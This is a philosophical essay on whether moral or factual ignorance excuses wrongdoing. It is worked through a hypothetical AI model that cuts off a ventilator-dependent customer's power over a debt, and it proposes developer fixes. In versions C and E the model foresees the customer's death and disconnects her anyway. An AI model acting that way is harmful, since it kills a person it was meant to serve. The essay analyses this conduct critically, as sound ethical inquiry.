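Volitionists such as Rosen, Zimmerman and Levy hold that people are to blame for a wrong done in ignorance only if it traces back to a wrong they did knowingly. Rosen also holds that people have duties to inform themselves and to reflect, and to reflect harder when others object or their own views seem to conflict. Quality-of-will theorists ask whether the act shows too little concern.

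A third group asks what one could reasonably have expected of the agent. FitzPatrick blames people who could have corrected their ignorance, given their abilities and opportunities, but didn't because of faults such as laziness or dogmatism. Wieland's point about access to the truth belongs here too. Biebel (2023), in *Reasonable standards and exculpating moral ignorance*, holds that ignorance excuses only if it doesn't come from failing to meet a reasonable epistemic standard, and that this condition explains both moral and factual excuses.

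The table gives the verdict on each version, supposing that the model isn't exempt.

| Version | Volitionism | Quality of will | Reasonable expectation | Sliwa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the file omits the ventilator | Excuse | Excuse | Excuse, unless it should have asked | Strong excuse, but something remains |
| B: it never does the subtraction | Excuse, unless it knowingly skipped a check | Depends on why it didn't check | Probably no excuse | Weaker excuse than in A |
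| C: it foresees the death but sees no harm | Same as B | No excuse, if the error is moral | No excuse, if it could have seen the harm | Slight excuse at most |
| D: the note plays no part | Same as B | Excuse for a mere lapse | Depends on how easy the note was to miss | Partial excuse |
| E: it thinks such harm permissible | Same as B | No excuse | No excuse, if it could have known better | Slight excuse at most |
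| Does the moral or factual label decide? | No | Yes, under the asymmetry thesis | No | No, though moral ignorance may be the weaker excuse |

The excuse weakens if the model knows that its files are incomplete. In one of Harman's examples, Carla puts something in Daniel's coffee that she thinks is equally likely to be poison or sugar. It is poison, and she is to blame because she knew the risk she was taking. Suppose the model knows that one in two hundred customers it cuts off depends on medical equipment that no file records. A volitionist will blame it only if it believed that running this risk was wrong.

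Alvarez and Littlejohn think that is too lenient. In their example, you write down ten things to do today, and a guardian angel tells you that nine are obligatory and one is forbidden. She offers to tell you which one is forbidden, but you decline. You don't believe any particular task is wrong, and you might not think it wrong to decline, but you seem to be at fault if you do all ten.

Sliwa thinks that even factual ignorance that looks blameless doesn't free an agent from every obligation. In an example of Rosen's, an investigator named Goldberg carefully follows the evidence and accuses Himmelfarb of embezzlement, but a colleague has framed Himmelfarb. If Himmelfarb goes to prison, Goldberg isn't a mere bystander, and he ought to feel deep regret and help to clear Himmelfarb's name. Rosen accepts that a blameless wrongdoer may have to apologise and make amends, but denies that this amounts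 to blame. In the model's case, most of these duties would fall on the supplier, since a model gives up nothing by apologising and has no money to give the family.

Unlike Emily the engineer, the model in Version B missed only an easy subtraction. With a person, we can only guess whether she could have done better, but a developer can give the same model the same file a hundred times. If it works out in ninety-seven runs that the battery will fail long before a crew arrives, it was able to do the subtraction. That still doesn't show that laziness or anything like it explains the three failures. A quality-of-will theorist would find better evidence elsewhere in the log. A model that calculates interest on the debt to the penny but never calculates how long a battery will last seems to care more about the debt.

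In Version C, the model has no excuse under the asymmetry thesis if it is wrong about morality. If "harm" is a descriptive word and the model has made an honest mistake about what it covers, Harman's exception for moral errors that rest on blameless non-moral ones seems to apply. I doubt Harman would accept that result, because the model knows that the customer will probably die, and her death is a reason against disconnecting her whether or not anyone calls it harm. On that reply, the verdict depends on the model's concern, and its use of the word "harm" is only a rough guide.

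The model's concern is mixed. It would have stopped if it had counted the death as a harm, but the death alone didn't stop it. Harman describes similarly mixed concern in Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who believes he ought to turn in Jim, an escaped slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Harman thinks Huck deserves praise for sparing Jim, because Jim's humanity moves him. She also thinks he deserves some blame for his belief, because Jim's humanity doesn't move him enough. Similarly, the model might deserve credit for protecting other customers and blame for how it classified this one.

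If an excuse depends on what it was reasonable to expect, we need to ask whether the model could have recognised the truth. Almost everybody knows that cutting off someone's breathing seriously harms her, and models' training text reflects this. If the model calls such a disconnection harmless once in a hundred runs, it could have got it right. If it does so every time, under every description, it may have lacked the ability, and then it has an excuse. The view therefore gives a model a better excuse the worse it is at recognising harm. This is awkward, though less so if blame then passes to the people who gave such a model control over electricity.

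Claire Field's paper *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* describes a close human parallel. Steve has taken detailed notes so that he can share out office space fairly, but a bird crashes into his window and he misses a line, which leaves some of his colleagues much worse off. Assuming he took reasonable care, he doesn't seem blameworthy. Arpaly and Schroeder agree that absent-mindedness is morally neutral, so a quality-of-will theorist can excuse the model if it overlooked the note in the way Steve missed his line. One lapse among thousands of files looks like Steve's, but it would look different if the model overlooked medical notes and never overlooked a missed payment.

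Only the volitionists readily excuse the model in Version E, on the same grounds as they excuse the Hittite lord. Harman would treat it like the Mafia man. Sliwa would ask how much worse it would have been for the model to disconnect her while believing this was wrong, and the answer is probably not much.

### Field's argument from neurodivergent people

A model that fails to respond to a death isn't necessarily callous. Field makes a related point about people, arguing against the view that blame depends entirely on how someone responds to the features that make acts right or wrong.

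Mike, one of Field's examples, is autistic and finds it hard to imagine how others will feel. He wants them to be well and believes that knowing the truth is always good for them. Sometimes his frankness hurts people. When his family explains why, he finds the explanations far-fetched and doubts that avoiding hurtful remarks could matter so much. Unlike Steve, who is only missing a detail, Mike fails to give hurt feelings the weight they deserve, so the quality-of-will theorists whom Field criticises seem to have to either blame or exempt him.

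Field finds it implausible either to blame Mike or to exempt him. Mike means well, so blaming him treats a different way of approaching the world as a moral fault. Exempting him would shut him out of the moral community, although autistic people deliberate, adopt moral rules and act on them. Field mentions Temple Grandin, who is autistic and known for her work on more humane slaughterhouses. People can find out what matters through advice and rules as well as empathy.

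Those other ways can go wrong. Field gives the example of a bad cook who can't taste why pasta water needs salt, sensibly follows a recipe, and leaves the salt out because of a misprint. Someone with a moral limitation might likewise ask a wise friend what to do, get bad advice for once, and do wrong. He was moved only by the thought that this was the right thing to do, which quality-of-will theorists don't accept as an excuse. But he did the best he could, which doesn't show a lack of good will.

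Field proposes that blame depends on whether someone responds to the moral reasons she can reasonably be expected to respond to, including the fact that an act is probably wrong. Bonnie, a psychopath, has memorized which acts people condemn. She takes the first taxi in the rain although a pregnant woman beside her urgently needs to get to hospital. Nothing Bonnie has learned covers this situation, so she has an excuse. But she would have no excuse for murdering the woman out of boredom. Even if she can't feel why murder is wrong, she knows that nearly everyone thinks it is, and that she would be risking doing something terrible for a trivial gain.

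The argument also applies to a model that handles its limits as Mike might. If the model recognises that it is unreliable about medical cases and refers this one to a supervisor, who wrongly tells it to go ahead, it has the kind of excuse Field describes. The model in version C consulted nobody. Its case is also more like Bonnie's murder case than her taxi case, because nearly everyone shares the judgement it needed. Field's account would therefore probably blame it, unless it couldn't use what it had learned about other people's judgements.

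Field's reasons for not exempting Mike apply less well to a language model. Shutting a person out of the moral community wrongs him, but it isn't clear that treating a model as exempt wrongs anyone. The limits of people like Mike also tend to be lasting features of their psychology, whereas a model's may appear or disappear depending on the wording of a prompt. Altehenger and colleagues would add that Tesber's designers could have given the taxi the concern it lacks. But the taxi couldn't have given itself that concern, so this seems a better reason for blaming the designers.

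### How people judge moral ignorance

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what people would say about such cases. Theisen and Andow (2026), in *The exculpatory potential of moral ignorance*, tested what people do say in two preregistered experiments with 500 participants in total. Participants rated how blameworthy people were for everyday moral transgressions they hadn't known were wrong, and how blameworthy they were for not knowing. The experiments examined three factors: whether the person had met her obligations in forming her beliefs, whether the moral evidence available to her was biased, and how difficult the moral question was.

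Biased evidence slightly reduced blame for both the belief and the act. People also gave less blame when the question was difficult, but this had nothing to do with ignorance serving as an excuse. Volitionists think it crucial whether the person had met her obligations, but this had no consistent effect. The two kinds of blame were strongly correlated, which we would expect if blame for the act depends on blame for the belief, but also if, as Harman thinks, both have a common source.

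Theisen and Andow then analysed only the participants who had passed checks on whether they accepted the story as described. Among these, moral ignorance had a moderate to large excusing effect when the person in the story had met her obligations and her evidence was biased. But only a third of participants passed both checks for that version. Theisen and Andow conclude that many people are reluctant to accept that a conscientious person might be unable to find the moral truth, which fits Sliwa's suspicion that readers resist such stories. The larger effect is weaker evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and people who accept such a story may already be more forgiving.

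Factual ignorance has a clearer effect on blame. In *Does Non-Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, Kissinger-Knox, Aragon and Mizrahi found that whether someone knows the facts surrounding what she does affects how much others blame her.

People also blame machines. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants blamed a human, a group and a robot to a fairly similar degree. In another, based on publicised AI failures, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI when the story described a moral violation, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. If people react to the ventilator case in the same way, the supplier's managers may escape attention they deserve. These findings don't establish whether a model is a fit target for blame.

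### What a developer would correct

A developer has to correct the error even if nobody is to blame for it, and the five versions need different corrections. The developer may not be able to tell them apart from the log, since in several versions the entry could be just "account overdue, supply ended".

In version A the model needs facts. The supplier could keep a register of customers who rely on medical equipment and have someone telephone before any disconnection. It should also make sure the model treats a blank entry as unknown rather than as "no". More moral instruction wouldn't help, because the model's principle is already sound.

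In version B, an ordinary program can make the missing inference. It would subtract the battery's six hours from the two days before a crew is free, and block the disconnection if the customer would have no power for any length of time.

In version D, the model needs to attend to what matters. The developer could require it to write down, before each disconnection, which entries in the file count against the disconnection and what will happen to the customer. This would also help in version B, because writing this down would prompt the model to do the sum. A longer policy document might not help, since the model already accepts the relevant principle and has only failed to connect it with the note.

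In version C the model would complete that form correctly, write that the customer will probably die, and disconnect her. Here the wording of the principle needs work, and the developer could add that ending a service on which someone's life depends counts as seriously harming that person. The developer should then test the model on cases that the new sentence doesn't obviously cover, such as a refrigerator that keeps a diabetic customer's insulin cold, or the heating in a house with a newborn in winter. If the model cuts these off, the new sentence has fixed one kind of case without correcting the misunderstanding, and the model probably needs training on many varied examples.

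None of these corrections would be enough in version E, where the model has the facts, draws the inference, notices the death and agrees that it is a serious harm. The developer would have to change what the model takes to be wrong. The supplier shouldn't let the model disconnect anyone until there is clear evidence that the change has worked.
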